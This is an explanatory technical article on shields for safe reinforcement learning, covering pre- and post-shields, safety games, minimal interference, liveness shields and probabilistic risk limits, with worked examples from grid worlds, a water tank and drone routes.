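# Shielding for safe reinforcement learning: enforcing safety and fairness by restricting an agent's actions

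## What is a shield, and what does it need to know?

A shield is a separate program that holds an automated decision-maker (the agent) to a stated rule. It checks each of the agent's actions at runtime and blocks or replaces any that would break the rule. Researchers in formal methods, the part of computer science that proves properties of programs mathematically, first built shields for hardware controllers. They later attached them to agents that learn by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a numerical reward. Shields are usually used to avoid collisions, but the rule can also limit how unequally a series of decisions treats two groups of people.

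*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) describes a grid world in which an agent has to cross a board of tiles to a goal. Some tiles hold lava and some are slippery. On a slippery tile, the agent has a 0.1 probability of sliding in the direction the tile tilts, whatever move it chose. Suppose the agent is on dry ground and proposes a step east, onto a slippery tile that tilts towards lava. The step itself does no harm, but once the agent is on that tile, no move rules out a slide into the lava. A shield with the rule "never enter lava" therefore overrides the agent, which means it blocks the proposed step and substitutes another, such as a step north onto more dry ground.

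The standard model of the board is a Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states (the tiles), a set of actions (the four moves) and, for each state s and action a, a probability P(s, a)(s′) of each next state s′. If D is the dry tile, T the tilted one, L the lava and G the goal, directly east of T, then P(D, east)(T) = 1, P(T, east)(G) = 0.9 and P(T, east)(L) = 0.1. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent reached that state.

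The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions. It may be random and may depend on the past. In reinforcement learning, every step also yields a reward, and the agent adjusts its policy to raise its expected total reward, usually giving later rewards less weight. A trace is the sequence of observations and decisions so far, for example D, east, T, east, L.

That trace breaks the rule, and no continuation can repair it. Rules of this kind, whose violations always show after finitely many steps, are called safety properties. A safety property can involve time. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) puts a robot on a 9-by-9 grid with four bombs and forbids it to stay on a bomb for more than two consecutive steps. If the state records both the robot's tile and how many consecutive steps it has spent on a bomb, this rule, too, becomes "never enter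 a bad state". "Reach the goal within thirty steps" is also a safety property, but "reach the goal eventually" is not, because an agent that hasn't reached the goal after a million steps might still get there.

### Why penalties do not do the job

An alternative to a shield is to write the rule into the reward. Pranger and Könighofer's agent earns 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for sliding into lava, so we might expect it to learn to avoid the lava.

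The agent may learn to avoid tile T, but only by standing on it. Until the agent first slides, it has no evidence that T differs from any other tile, and with a slide probability of 0.1, the first slide takes ten visits on average. That slide is harmless in a simulator, but it would destroy a real drone.

The second problem is that the best policy under these rewards can still be unsafe, and more training does not fix that. Going east from T earns 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8 on average. A detour over dry ground earns 1 for certain, but later. If each step of delay multiplies the value of a reward by 0.95, a detour five steps longer is worth only 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77 by comparison. The best policy is then to walk across T every time and land in the lava on one run in ten, because the expected loss from the lava is smaller than the loss from the delay.

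In the experiment, Pranger and Könighofer found that the unshielded agent settled on a reasonable reward but kept falling into lava throughout training. Continued exploration could also produce this pattern, so the arithmetic above may not fully explain it. With a harsher penalty of −10, the risky step is worth −0.1 and the detour is the better choice. But the agent still has to fall in to learn about the penalty, and harsh penalties can impair learning. On the bomb grid, Alshiekh and colleagues ran an unshielded learner with large penalties for unsafe actions, and it never reached the maximum reward that both the shielded learner and the ordinary unshielded one attained. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) add in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* that a hand-written reward can omit a detail that the agent then exploits, and that a policy trained on a correct reward can still fail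 in situations unlike its training.

Penalties can still be useful. In their 2025 review *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Bettina Könighofer and four co-authors describe a drone delivery task in which an unshielded agent eventually learned to avoid a second, hostile drone. It ended up with about the same reward as the shielded agent, but only after many more training steps and a good number of collisions. Where collisions do little harm, that may be acceptable, and penalties have the advantage that they don't require a model of the environment to be written first.

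### Before the agent or after it

A shield can stand in two places. A pre-shield gives the agent a list of permitted actions before it chooses. On tile D the list might read north, south, west. A post-shield lets the agent choose first and then checks the choice. Write A(s) for the set of permitted actions in state s. The pre-shield outputs A(s) itself, and the post-shield computes

post(s, a) = a if a is in A(s), and f(s, a) otherwise,

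where f picks a substitute from A(s).

The designer can choose f in several ways. It can return a fixed fallback such as braking, the permitted action with the lowest risk, or the permitted action that the agent rates highest. Krasowski and colleagues also describe drawing a permitted action at random, or taking the one closest to the proposed action. Choosing the closest action makes sense for steering angles, but less so for compass moves. Alshiekh and colleagues let the agent submit a ranked list of actions, and the shield takes the first permitted one.

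The choice between a pre-shield and a post-shield often depends on the learning software. A pre-shield needs an algorithm that accepts a list of forbidden actions as an extra input. A post-shield works with any algorithm, and even with an already trained agent that was not designed for a shield. The two also affect learning differently.

Logically, though, pre-shields and post-shields are nearly interchangeable. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) describes how to convert between them. To get a pre-shield from a post-shield, give the post-shield every possible action and list those it returns unchanged. To get a post-shield from a pre-shield, let listed actions through and replace the rest with a safe one. The first conversion loses information about which substitute the post-shield would have used. The paper describes these conversions for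 a more general kind of shield, whose input is the whole history and the probabilities with which the agent is about to choose each action. This matters for agents that randomise, and for rules under which the permitted actions depend on earlier risks.

### Correctness and minimal interference

In *Shield Synthesis*, Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues (2015) set two requirements for a shield, correctness and minimal interference, and both are still used. Correctness means that every run of the agent together with its shield obeys the rule, whatever the agent proposes. Minimal interference means that the shield leaves acceptable behaviour alone.

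Bloem and colleagues give the example of a traffic light at the crossing of a highway and a farm road. The two roads must never have green at the same time, and both must have red when an emergency vehicle approaches. A shield that always shows red on both roads is correct, but it lets no traffic through. With one signal for the emergency vehicle and one for each light, there are eight combinations, and the two rules forbid four of them. Their shield changes exactly those four. For instance, it turns a double green into green for the highway and red for the farm road. In the other four cases it leaves the controller's output unchanged, which preserves any handling of rush hours or pedestrians that was designed into the controller.

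*Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) makes the two demands precise in a way that covers most kinds of shield. For a given agent, a shield's interference set contains every situation (a trace plus the latest observation) in which the shield would change something the agent might do. A shield that never changes anything has an empty interference set but is in general incorrect, while one that ignores the agent and replays a known safe policy is correct but interferes all the time. The ideal shield is correct and, for every agent, has an interference set contained in that of every other correct shield. If such a shield exists, it never changes the actions of an agent that already obeys the rule on every possible run. It is also unique as a pre-shield, and unique up to the choice of substitute actions as a post-shield.

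It makes more sense to judge an agent's behaviour by all the runs it could produce than by a single run. In the run D, east, T, east, G, the agent crosses the tilted tile and happens not to slide, so it avoids the lava and commits no violation. Cano Córdoba points out that an earlier definition, which judged single runs, implies that a minimally interfering shield should have allowed this one. No correct shield can do this, because the lucky and unlucky runs are identical at the moment the shield has to decide.

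A best shield does not always exist. Suppose an agent has two actions, a and b, and the rule is that a must occur at least once. A correct shield has to force an a eventually, say after k repetitions of b. But an agent that was about to play b once more and then a would be overridden unnecessarily. Waiting longer only moves the problem to a later step, so there is no best shield. This rule is not a safety property, because no finite string of b's breaks it, and such cases are one reason most work on shields sticks to safety properties. For those, in a fully observed environment with finitely many states, a best shield exists whenever the rule can be enforced.

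### What goes into a shield

A shield needs a rule, a model of whatever part of the environment matters for the rule, and a view of the current state.

A water tank example from Alshiekh and colleagues shows how little the model may need to contain. The rule is that the 100-litre tank must neither overflow nor run dry, and that the inlet valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The model gives only ranges for the flow, without probabilities. An open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres per second, and between 0 and 1 litre per second flows out. These ranges are enough to show that the valve must not open when the level is above 93 litres, because three seconds at 2 litres per second adds 6 litres, which would bring a tank at 94 litres to its limit. The model leaves out the heater, even though the agent's task is to save heating energy, which depends on the water level in some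 unknown way.

The model must include everything the real tank can do, but it may also include things that never happen. These extra possibilities make the shield block some actions that are actually safe. For example, if the true inflow never exceeded 1.5 litres per second, opening the valve at 95 litres would be harmless, but the shield would still block it. Interference is therefore minimal only relative to the model.

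The shield's view of the state can differ from the agent's. In the same paper, an agent plays the submarine game *Seaquest* from raw screen images, while its shield reads the submarine's depth, its oxygen and the number of divers aboard directly from the simulator. In other settings, someone has to write a translation from the agent's observations into the states of the shield's model, and any mistake in the translation can make the shield fail. For example, a shield that keeps a drone out of every state labelled "collision" can still let it hit a wall that its camera doesn't recognise. Some rules also require the shield to store information about the past, such as how many seconds ago the valve last moved.

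A shield does not need information about the agent's internals or the reward. The same shield works with a lookup table or a deep neural network, and the agent can be retrained without building a new one. This is a large part of the appeal, because the network may be far too big to analyse, while the rule and the relevant physics can be written on one page. For the bomb grid, Alshiekh and colleagues computed their shield in two seconds.

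Alshiekh and colleagues say the main downside of their approach is that it needs a model of the environment. They argue that this is unavoidable, because if the permitted actions depend on the state of the environment, the shield needs at least a rough account of which actions are unsafe in which states. That seems right, and it means shielding suits an agent that is new to a fairly well-understood environment much better than one exploring an unknown environment. If every available action could lead to disaster, no shield can be correct, and the designer has to relax the rule or settle for the least bad action.

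### From circuits to learning agents

Methods for enforcing rules on running programs existed before shields. Bloem and colleagues cite a method by Schneider that halts the program at a violation, one by Ligatti and colleagues that suppresses or inserts actions, and one by Falcone and colleagues that holds actions back until they have proved safe. None of these works for a reactive system such as a traffic light controller, which cannot stop or wait because it must produce an output at every tick of the clock.

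The 2015 paper dealt with hardware designs that were too complex to verify or came from a supplier who kept the source code secret. It assumed that the design was nearly always right and sought to guarantee a few critical properties. A learning agent, by contrast, is constantly wrong early in training, and its actions have consequences beyond its own outputs. A shield can enforce a rule about traffic lights by setting the signals itself, but a rule about the level of a tank concerns the outside world. The 2017 framework of Alshiekh and colleagues, two of whom had also worked on the 2015 paper, therefore added a model of the environment to the construction of the shield. Related ideas developed separately. In supervisory control theory, which dates from the 1980s, a high-level controller disables certain actions of the controllers below it. Fulton and Platzer developed a method closely related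 to shielding from automated theorem proving.

Three similar techniques are easy to confuse with shields. Constrained policy optimisation, which *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) introduced, limits a policy's expected cost and bounds how far each update can exceed that limit. *Physical AI* (2026) notes that a constraint on expected cost cannot guarantee that any individual action is safe. Safety filters in control engineering also monitor and adjust actions at runtime, but they typically rely on a machine's continuous dynamics and on tools that *Safety with Agency* (2025) lists, such as control barrier functions and model predictive control. The shields described here are built from a logical rule and a finite model instead. One-off verification proves that a particular finished policy obeys the rule, so it gives no protection while the policy is still changing.

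## How does a shield rule out every violation?

A shield allows or blocks one action at a time, but a rule applies to the whole run. The shield must therefore block more than the actions that break the rule immediately. Some actions, like the step onto the tilted tile, are harmless in themselves but put the agent in a position where it can no longer be sure of avoiding a violation. The classical construction finds all such positions in advance by treating the agent and its environment as opponents in a game and working backwards from the violations.

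### From a rule to a game

Alshiekh and colleagues construct a shield starting from two finite automata. An automaton is a set of states with arrows between them, and it follows one arrow for each new observation and action. The first encodes the rule. The bomb rule needs three ordinary states, for zero, one or two consecutive steps on a bomb, and a third consecutive step leads to an error state with no way out. Every safety property in linear temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always" and "next", translates into an automaton of this kind.

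The second automaton, the abstraction, models the environment. Like the tank's flow ranges, it must cover everything the real environment can do. It contains no probabilities, so a tile where the agent slides one time in ten is modeled as having two possible outcomes.

The two automata then run side by side, and each state of the game is a pair with one state from each automaton. In every turn, the environment picks the next observation, the agent picks an action, and both automata move to their next states. The agent loses if the rule automaton ever reaches its error state, and wins if play continues forever without reaching it. This is called a safety game. If the environment does something the abstraction excludes, play moves to a "paradise state", where the agent has won for good. This is the right way to solve the game because the shield only has to work in environments that fit the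 abstraction, but it also means that the guarantee covers only those environments.

Modeling the environment as an opponent covers every possibility at once, even though most environments aren't adversarial. An agent that wins against the worst opponent also wins when the environment behaves randomly.

### Working backwards from the violations

Let F be the set of game states in which the rule is still intact, and T(s, a) the set of states that can follow when the agent takes action a in state s. Start with W₀ = F and repeat:

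Wᵢ₊₁ = the states s in Wᵢ for which some action a has all of T(s, a) inside Wᵢ.

Each round removes the states in which every action might lead out of the current set. When a round removes nothing, the computation stops, and the remaining set W is the winning region. In state s the shield permits exactly the actions a for which all of T(s, a) lies in W.

Adding a ledge to the earlier lava board gives a small example. The agent starts on a dry tile A. It can go north to another dry tile, H, where it can wait indefinitely, or drop east over the ledge to a dry tile B. It cannot climb back, and the only way on from B is east onto the tilted tile T. From T, it either reaches the goal G, where it can stay, or slides into the lava.

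The first round removes T, because every move from it may end in lava. The second removes B, which leads only to T. The third removes nothing, so W consists of A, H and G. The shield lets the agent go north from A but blocks the drop to B, even though B itself is not lava. The goal is also in W, but the agent can never reach it, because the only route crosses T.

On a finite game the computation always ends, since the set can only shrink. If the program tracks which states lose an action whenever another state drops out, the total work is proportional to the number of states times the number of actions, as Cano Córdoba notes. However, the number of states is itself a product, and every counter or timer in the rule multiplies it. On an infinite game graph the rounds may never end. For these games, *Learning-Based Synthesis of Safety Controllers* (2019) proposes learning a suitable set of safe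 states instead of computing it round by round.

### The water tank, worked through

In the water tank example of Alshiekh and colleagues, enforcing the three-second rule for the valve requires remembering how long the valve must keep its setting. The valve is open or closed and must stay that way for two, one or zero more seconds, which makes six conditions. The paper's game has 602 states, which fits six valve conditions times 100 water levels, plus one error state and one paradise state.

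The level changes each second by the inflow minus the outflow, so it rises by 0 to 2 litres with the valve open and falls by 0 to 1 litre with the valve closed. If levels are counted in whole litres and 1 to 99 are safe, two rounds of elimination remove every state from which safety can't be guaranteed.

| Valve condition | Levels removed in round 1 | Levels removed in round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Must stay open 2 more seconds | 98, 99 | 96, 97 |
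| Must stay open 1 more second | 98, 99 | none |
| Must stay closed 2 more seconds | 1 | 2 |
| Must stay closed 1 more second | 1 | none |
| Free to switch, open or closed | none | none |

Only nine of the 594 safe combinations are lost, and the shield's limits follow from them. Opening a closed valve at level x can lead to level x + 2 with two more seconds to go. The highest surviving level in that condition is 95, so x can be at most 93. Closing an open valve at level x can lead to level x − 1 with two more seconds to go. The lowest surviving level in that condition is 3, so x must be at least 4. Alshiekh and colleagues report the same two limits. Their program computed the shield in less than a second.

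### Why a check of one step is enough

At runtime the shield only looks up whether an action is sure to lead to a state in W. This check rules out all future violations, by induction. Because the last round removed no states, every state in W has at least one action that keeps play inside W whatever the environment does, so the shield always has an action to permit. Any permitted action leads to another state in W, where the same argument applies. Play that starts in W therefore never leaves it, and W contains no violations.

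This proof does not depend on the agent's policy, so the guarantee covers an untrained agent as well as a trained one. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) states the general result that, under a shield, every outcome of any strategy is safe, both during and after learning.

A shield cannot rule out every *violation* by looking only one step ahead. As *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) points out, a car one metre from a wall is safe if it is parked but lethal at high speed. Suppose that at each step a car can change its speed by at most 1, then moves as many cells as its new speed. At speed 3 with two free cells ahead, it can brake to speed 2 and end the step in the last free cell. On the next step it can only brake to speed 1, so it moves one more cell and hits the wall. Stopping from speed v takes (v −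 1) + (v − 2) + … + 1 = v(v − 1)/2 free cells. The rounds of removal find this braking distance without being given the formula.

In that example the state includes the speed. Cano and colleagues consider the case where the state records only positions, but the rule limits speed, acceleration or jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). The shield must then store the latest position to enforce a limit on speed, the latest two for acceleration and the latest three for jerk, and they prove that less memory is not enough in general. When a rule combines several such limits, their method solves the game for speed first and discards the lost states before solving it for acceleration. In their experiments, this took substantially less computation than the straightforward construction.

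### Why no correct shield can interfere less

Minimal interference needs a second argument, which shows that the shield had to block every action it blocks.

A state is removed in the first round if every action there may break the rule immediately. It is removed in round i if every action may lead to a violation or to a state removed earlier, so the environment can force a violation within i steps. Suppose another shield allows an action that can lead to a removed state. If the agent proposes that action and the environment moves to the removed state, neither the agent nor its shield can then rule out a violation, so the other shield is not correct. Every correct shield must therefore block at least what this one blocks. Cano Córdoba proves this for the pre-shield and for post-shields, whose substitute actions can come from any fixed policy that wins the game.

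A shield may block an action that is harmless because the real environment is milder than the abstraction. Alshiekh and colleagues show why this is necessary by constructing a second environment that agrees with the abstraction and with everything the shield has observed so far, and that assigns a positive probability to every outcome the abstraction allows. In this second environment, the blocked action carries a risk of violation whatever the agent does afterwards. The shield's observations can't distinguish the two environments, so it has to block the action in both. The argument is sound, but it doesn't help a designer whose abstraction is needlessly coarse.

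In earlier work, *Correct-by-synthesis reinforcement learning with temporal logic constraints*, Wen, Ehlers and Topcu (2015) computed the same set of permitted actions and called it a maximally permissive strategy. It includes every winning strategy, and a learning algorithm searches within it for the one that earns the most reward. For safety rules, a unique maximally permissive strategy exists whenever the agent can win at all.

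### When the opponent is chance

As Cano Córdoba states, the construction takes into account any outcome with a non-zero probability, no matter how low. On the board with the ledge, the shield would be the same whether the probability of a slide were one in ten or one in a billion.

In a random world, this can leave the agent with no permitted actions. Suppose that on every tile of a board, the agent has a tiny chance of slipping one tile in any direction, whatever action it takes. The first round removes the tiles next to the lava, the second removes their neighbours, and so on until every tile has been removed, including the one where the agent starts. No correct shield exists in that case, even if the agent is very unlikely to reach the lava.

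How much this matters depends on where the uncertainty comes from. Assuming the worst case is sensible when there is an adversary, and it suits the tank, where the flow has hard physical limits. In Pranger and Könighofer's second grid world, an adversary tries to catch the agent, and they set the permitted risk to zero. On the slippery board, they allow a risk of 0.01 or 0.001. A shield that accepts some risk needs the probabilities that the safety game leaves out.

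### Rules that no finite run can break

A warehouse robot should never drop a parcel, and it should eventually deliver the parcel. The first rule is a safety property. The second is a liveness property, which requires that something good happens at some point, so no finite run violates it.

The game can still be defined for such a rule, and an algorithm can find the states from which the robot is able to deliver. But checking one step at a time doesn't ensure that the robot delivers. A robot that circles next to the loading bay forever never leaves those states, because it could still deliver after each lap. The induction proves only that delivery always remains possible.

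A deadline would turn the demand into a safety rule, but someone has to choose the deadline. If it is tight, the shield blocks useful detours. If it is generous, the shield does nothing for a long time and then takes full control of the agent's actions.

*Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) avoids the deadline. Its shields, called STARs (Strategy-Template-based Adaptive Runtime Shields), are post-shields for all ω-regular rules, the rules about infinite runs that a finite automaton can express. These include "eventually" rules, "again and again" rules, and combinations of these with safety rules.

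A strategy template marks individual actions in individual states. The robot must never take an *unsafe* action. It may take a *co-live* action, which might be a turn away from the loading bay, for a while but must eventually stop. A *live group* is a set of actions, such as the turns towards the bay. If the robot keeps returning to states where it could take one of them, it must keep taking one. Every policy that respects these marks satisfies the rule. Because the template doesn't fix when the robot takes each action, a finite list of marks can represent infinitely many winning strategies.

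Finding a template takes no more computation in the worst case than finding a single strategy, according to the longer version of the paper that Anand, Nayak and colleagues (2025) posted a year earlier. But the computation needed rises steeply with the complexity of the rule, which appears in the exponent.

### The enforcement parameter

STARs work on agents that choose at random. Let μ(a) be the probability that the agent gives to action a. The shield replaces it with a weight:

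- 0, if a is unsafe;
- μ(a) − γ × (number of times the agent has taken a here), if a is co-live;
- μ(a) + γ × (number of visits to the group's states since the agent last took an action of the group), if a is in a live group;
- μ(a) otherwise.

It then sets negative weights to zero and rescales the rest to sum to 1. Next, it removes every action whose weight is now at most a small threshold θ, and rescales again. The enforcement parameter γ sets how quickly the pressure grows.

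Suppose that at a junction the robot turns towards the bay with probability 0.1 and drives on with probability 0.9. The turn is the only action in a live group, and θ is 0.05. After n passes without a turn, the probability of driving on falls to 0.9/(1 + γn). Once this reaches 0.05, the shield rules out driving on, so the robot is certain to turn.

| γ | Chance of no turn in ten passes | Passes after which the turn is certain |
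|---|---|---|
| no shield | 35% | never certain |
| 0.01 | 23% | 1,700 |
| 0.1 | 1% | 170 |
| 1 | practically 0 | 17 |

A small γ leaves the trained behaviour nearly intact but makes the delivery late. Increasing γ makes the delivery earlier but interferes more with what the agent was trained to do. The operator can change γ during the run, for instance to send a robot to its charging station when the battery is low.

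For a rule like "at least one a", no shield interferes minimally, since waiting one step longer always interferes less with some agent. STARs offer a family of shields instead. Anand and colleagues prove that for any length of history and any tolerance ε, some setting of γ and θ lowers the probability of each history of that length by less than ε, as long as the history can still be extended to satisfy the rule. If the agent can satisfy the rule from every state, its discounted reward also falls by less than ε. The same holds for its average reward per step if the environment is also connected well enough for the agent to alternate forever between earning reward and working toward satisfying the rule. No such bound on interference exists for actions that the rule forbids outright, because the shield must block them however much that interferes with the agent.

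The designer also chooses whether the shield must enforce a rule "surely", meaning on every possible run, as if an opponent chose the random outcomes, or "almost surely", meaning with probability 1. Suppose the robot needs a lift to make a delivery, and the lift answers each call with probability one half. Sure delivery is impossible because an opponent could withhold the lift forever, but a robot that keeps calling will get it with probability 1. For either guarantee, the designer needs to know which outcomes are possible, but not their probabilities. For safety rules, the weaker guarantee is no easier to meet, because a violation takes finitely many steps, so any possible violation has a positive probability.

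Some liveness rules can be satisfied only under certain assumptions about the environment. *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, 2025) includes these assumptions in the rule. When an assumption fails, a program repairs the rule during the run and weakens the goals only where necessary. In tests on a mine pump and on *Seaquest*, agents with this shield kept a near-optimal reward and complied with the rule throughout.

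### What the experiments add

A guarantee that the agent will eventually do something is weak. Anand and colleagues point out that in a well-connected environment, an agent that gives every action some positive probability will reach every place again and again with probability 1, even without a shield, though this may take an extremely long time. The practical value of STARs therefore depends on how often the agent does what the rule requires, which the experiments measure.

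The first test used 383 random grids with sides of 5 to 13 cells. A robot trained for average reward also had to keep returning to a marked region, and each run lasted 100,000 steps. As γ rose, the robot visited the region more often and earned less reward. Both effects were stronger when the region was far from the rewards. At similar levels of reward, STARs produced far more visits than a naive method that only makes the robot's choices more random. The naive method's visits never rose above a very low rate. Anand and colleagues could not compare STARs with the closest earlier liveness shield because its software is not public.

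A second test, of size, used *Overcooked-AI*, a game in which two agents cook together. The rule required certain soups again and again. The games had between 68,000 and 2.2 million states. Computing the shield took about an hour and was done only once, before the agents started.

The third test, *LunarLander*, had no accurate finite model. The lander's state has eight continuous dimensions, which Anand and colleagues replaced with a 60-by-60 grid of positions on which each engine command moves the lander by one cell. The trained policy landed safely but without regard to the landing pad, which it hit in 10.5% of 200 random starts. A pure safety shield, meant to keep the lander from leaving the area or touching down off the pad, raised this to 31% but increased the average length of successful landings from 5,868 to 8,082 steps. With STARs, the lander hit the pad in 87% of cases and needed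 4,650 steps. None of the theorems apply here because the grid is not a conservative abstraction of the lander.

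## Can a shield allow a small risk and still guarantee a limit?

A rule that tolerates some risk requires the probability of ever reaching a bad state to be at most ν, a number such as 0.01 or 0.2. Setting ν = 0 gives the strict rule that a safety game enforces. A shield can guarantee such a limit for every agent, but unlike a shield for the strict rule, it cannot avoid restricting some agents that already respect the limit.

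The limit applies to a policy, not to a single run, so an agent that slides into lava on one run in twenty obeys a limit of 0.1. Failures still add up over many runs. With ν = 0.01, an agent may fail ten times on average in a thousand training episodes without exceeding the limit.

To enforce a limit, the designer first computes how safe the agent could be from each state. Write V_min(s) for the lowest probability of ever reaching a bad state that any policy can achieve from s. It is 1 in a bad state, and elsewhere

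V_min(s) = the minimum, over all actions a, of Σ P(s, a)(s′) × V_min(s′),

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. A program can find these values by starting with 0 for every state that isn't bad and applying the equation again and again, a method called value iteration. On the board with the ledge, V_min is 0.1 on the tilted tile T and on tile B, which leads only to T. It is 0 on A, H and G.

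The sum for a single action is that action's risk, the probability of failure if the agent takes the action now and acts as safely as possible afterwards. A policy can meet the limit ν only if V_min of the starting state is at most ν.

### Comparing each action with the safest one

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, compare each action's risk with the lowest risk available in the same state. Their δ-shield permits action a in state s if

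δ × risk(s, a) ≤ V_min(s).

The number δ lies between 0 and 1. With δ = 1 the shield permits only the safest actions, with δ = 0.5 it permits actions up to twice as risky as the safest one, and with δ = 0 it blocks nothing. Because the shield keeps the risks in a table, an operator can change δ during a run. Jansen and colleagues suggest lowering δ temporarily when the agent stops making progress.

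A relative comparison always allows at least one action, whereas a fixed threshold of 0.2 would leave an agent with no allowed action in any state where every action carries a risk of 0.3. Jansen and colleagues first tried the δ-shield in the game PAC-MAN, where it raised the agent's training scores. They computed the risks over only the next ten steps, partly because the probability of failing at some point in an endless run is often 1.

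But the δ-shield does not guarantee any particular limit. Heck and colleagues show this with a small MDP, which we can picture as a drone flying three legs of a route. On each of the first two legs, it can take a shortcut with a 0.1 probability of crashing or a detour with none. The third leg has no detour and a 0.1 probability of crashing. Let ν be 0.2.

At the start of every leg, the lowest achievable risk is 0.1. Taking a shortcut and then flying as safely as possible has a risk of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19. With δ = 0.5, the shield permits the shortcut on both legs because 0.5 × 0.19 = 0.095 is less than 0.1. A drone that takes both shortcuts crashes with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.19 = 0.271, which is over the limit.

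No other value of δ solves the problem. If δ is above about 0.53, the shield blocks both shortcuts, although the drone could safely take either one alone. If δ is lower, the shield permits both. The shield makes a new comparison on each leg, without counting the risk that the drone has already taken. On a route with ten optional shortcuts before the last leg, a shield with δ = 0.5 would permit them all, and a drone that took them all would crash with probability 1 − 0.9¹¹ ≈ 0.69.

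Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that a sequence of bad choices can break the rule with high probability. Heck and colleagues prove that for every δ and every limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is an MDP in which the δ-shield permits a choice that puts the agent's risk over the limit, whatever it does next. For δ = 0.5 and a limit of ν = 0.2, this happens when the safest action has a risk of 0.2 and another has a risk of 0.28.

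The δ-shield can also be too strict. If the safest action has no risk, every δ above 0 blocks every risky action, even when the riskiest one is well within the limit. An additive version, which uses the difference between the two risks instead of their ratio, avoids this problem but still doesn't account for past risks.

The obvious fix is to have the shield remember what the drone has done. On the three-leg route, it could then block the second shortcut only if the drone has taken the first. If the drone doesn't randomise, the crash probability never exceeds 0.19, and the shield overrides only a drone that would otherwise have broken the limit.

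### Why no shield can be both safe and fully permissive

Memory is enough on that route because such a drone always arrives at the same place if it survives the first leg. Memory is no longer enough when chance can send the drone to different places. Heck and colleagues prove that for every ν strictly between 0 and 1, there is a five-state MDP in which no shield can meet the classical demands of both correctness and minimal interference. A shield is correct if every shielded policy respects the limit, and it interferes minimally if it leaves unchanged any policy that already respects the limit.

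The proof uses an example in which a storm blows a drone into a left or right valley with equal probability. Each valley has a safe route and a route on which the drone is certain to crash. The probability of a crash must be at most ν = 0.5. A drone that would take the fatal route in only one valley meets this limit, since it crashes with probability 0.5, but a drone that would take it in both valleys is certain to crash.

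Suppose a shield meets both demands and is attached to a reckless drone that takes the fatal route wherever it lands. There are two possibilities.

- The shield overrides the reckless drone in the left valley. In that case it also overrides a drone that takes the fatal route on the left but would have flown safely on the right. In the left valley, the two drones have the same history and propose the same action, so the shield receives the same input from both. But the drone that is reckless only on the left respects the limit, and the shield should have left it alone.
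- The shield does not override the reckless drone in the left valley. Then it must do so in the right valley, since otherwise the drone would be certain to crash. By the same reasoning, it also overrides a drone that is reckless only on the right, and that drone respects the limit too.

Both possibilities contradict the assumption, so no such shield exists.

For other limits, Heck and colleagues add a random step before this example. With a limit of ν = 0.2, the drone could crash at once with probability 0.1, escape the storm with probability 0.7 and end up in one of the valleys with probability 0.2. If r is its crash probability in the valleys, its total crash probability is 0.1 + 0.2r. This is at most 0.2 exactly when r is at most 0.5, so the earlier argument applies.

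The proof uses only the fact that two different drones can give the shield identical input, so it holds however much memory or computing power the shield has, and whether or not it randomises. The limit depends on the drone's behaviour in both valleys, but the shield has no information about what the drone would have done in the valley where it did not land. When ν = 0, a fatal choice in one valley breaks the rule whatever happens in the other. The shield therefore does not need the missing information, which is why a best shield exists for the strict rule.

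### Best-case and worst-case assumptions

If a shield cannot determine what the agent would have done on the other branches, its designer can build in an assumption. Heck and colleagues define an optimistic shield, based on the assumption that the agent would have been as safe as possible on those branches, and a pessimistic shield, based on the assumption that it would have been as unsafe as possible.

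Both shields keep a running total. At step k, let s_k be the state, d_k the probabilities with which the agent is about to choose its actions, and Pr(h_k) the probability of the history up to that point. Let Q_min(s_k, d_k) be the probability of failure if the agent makes this choice and then acts as safely as possible. V_max and Q_max are the same quantities as V_min and Q_min for an agent that acts as dangerously as possible. The totals, which include the choice now under review, are

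incurred risk = Σ Pr(h_k) × (Q_min(s_k, d_k) − V_min(s_k)),

incurred safety = Σ Pr(h_k) × (V_max(s_k) − Q_max(s_k, d_k)).

Incurred risk measures how much more dangerous the agent's choices have been than the safest ones, and incurred safety measures how much less dangerous they have been than the worst ones. The factor Pr(h_k) gives a dangerous choice little weight if the agent rarely has the chance to make it.

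The optimistic shield permits a choice as long as the incurred risk is at most ν − V_min(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. The pessimistic shield permits a choice once the incurred safety is at least V_max(s₀) − ν. When either shield blocks a choice, it restricts the agent to the safest actions in that state.

In the three-leg example, V_min(s₀) is 0.1 and V_max(s₀) is 0.271. With ν = 0.2, the optimistic shield can let the agent incur 0.1 of risk, and the pessimistic shield demands 0.071 of safety. Heck and colleagues consider an agent that chooses between the first shortcut and the detour by tossing a coin:

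- Its incurred risk is 0.5 × 0.19 + 0.5 × 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.045. This is below 0.1, so the optimistic shield permits the coin toss.
- Its incurred safety is 0.271 − (0.5 × 0.271 + 0.5 × 0.19) = 0.0405. This is below 0.071, so the pessimistic shield refuses the coin toss and makes the drone take the detour.

The next leg shows how each assumption can go wrong. Suppose that after its coin toss, the drone always tries to take the second shortcut. If it took the first shortcut and survived (probability 0.45), the second adds 0.45 × 0.09 = 0.0405, for a total incurred risk of 0.0855. If it took the detour, the second shortcut adds 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.045, for a total of 0.09. Both totals are below the limit of 0.1, so the optimistic shield never interferes. Yet the drone's overall crash probability is 0.5 × 0.271 + 0.5 × 0.19 = 0.2305, which exceeds the limit because on each branch the shield counts only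 that branch's risk and treats the other branch as safe.

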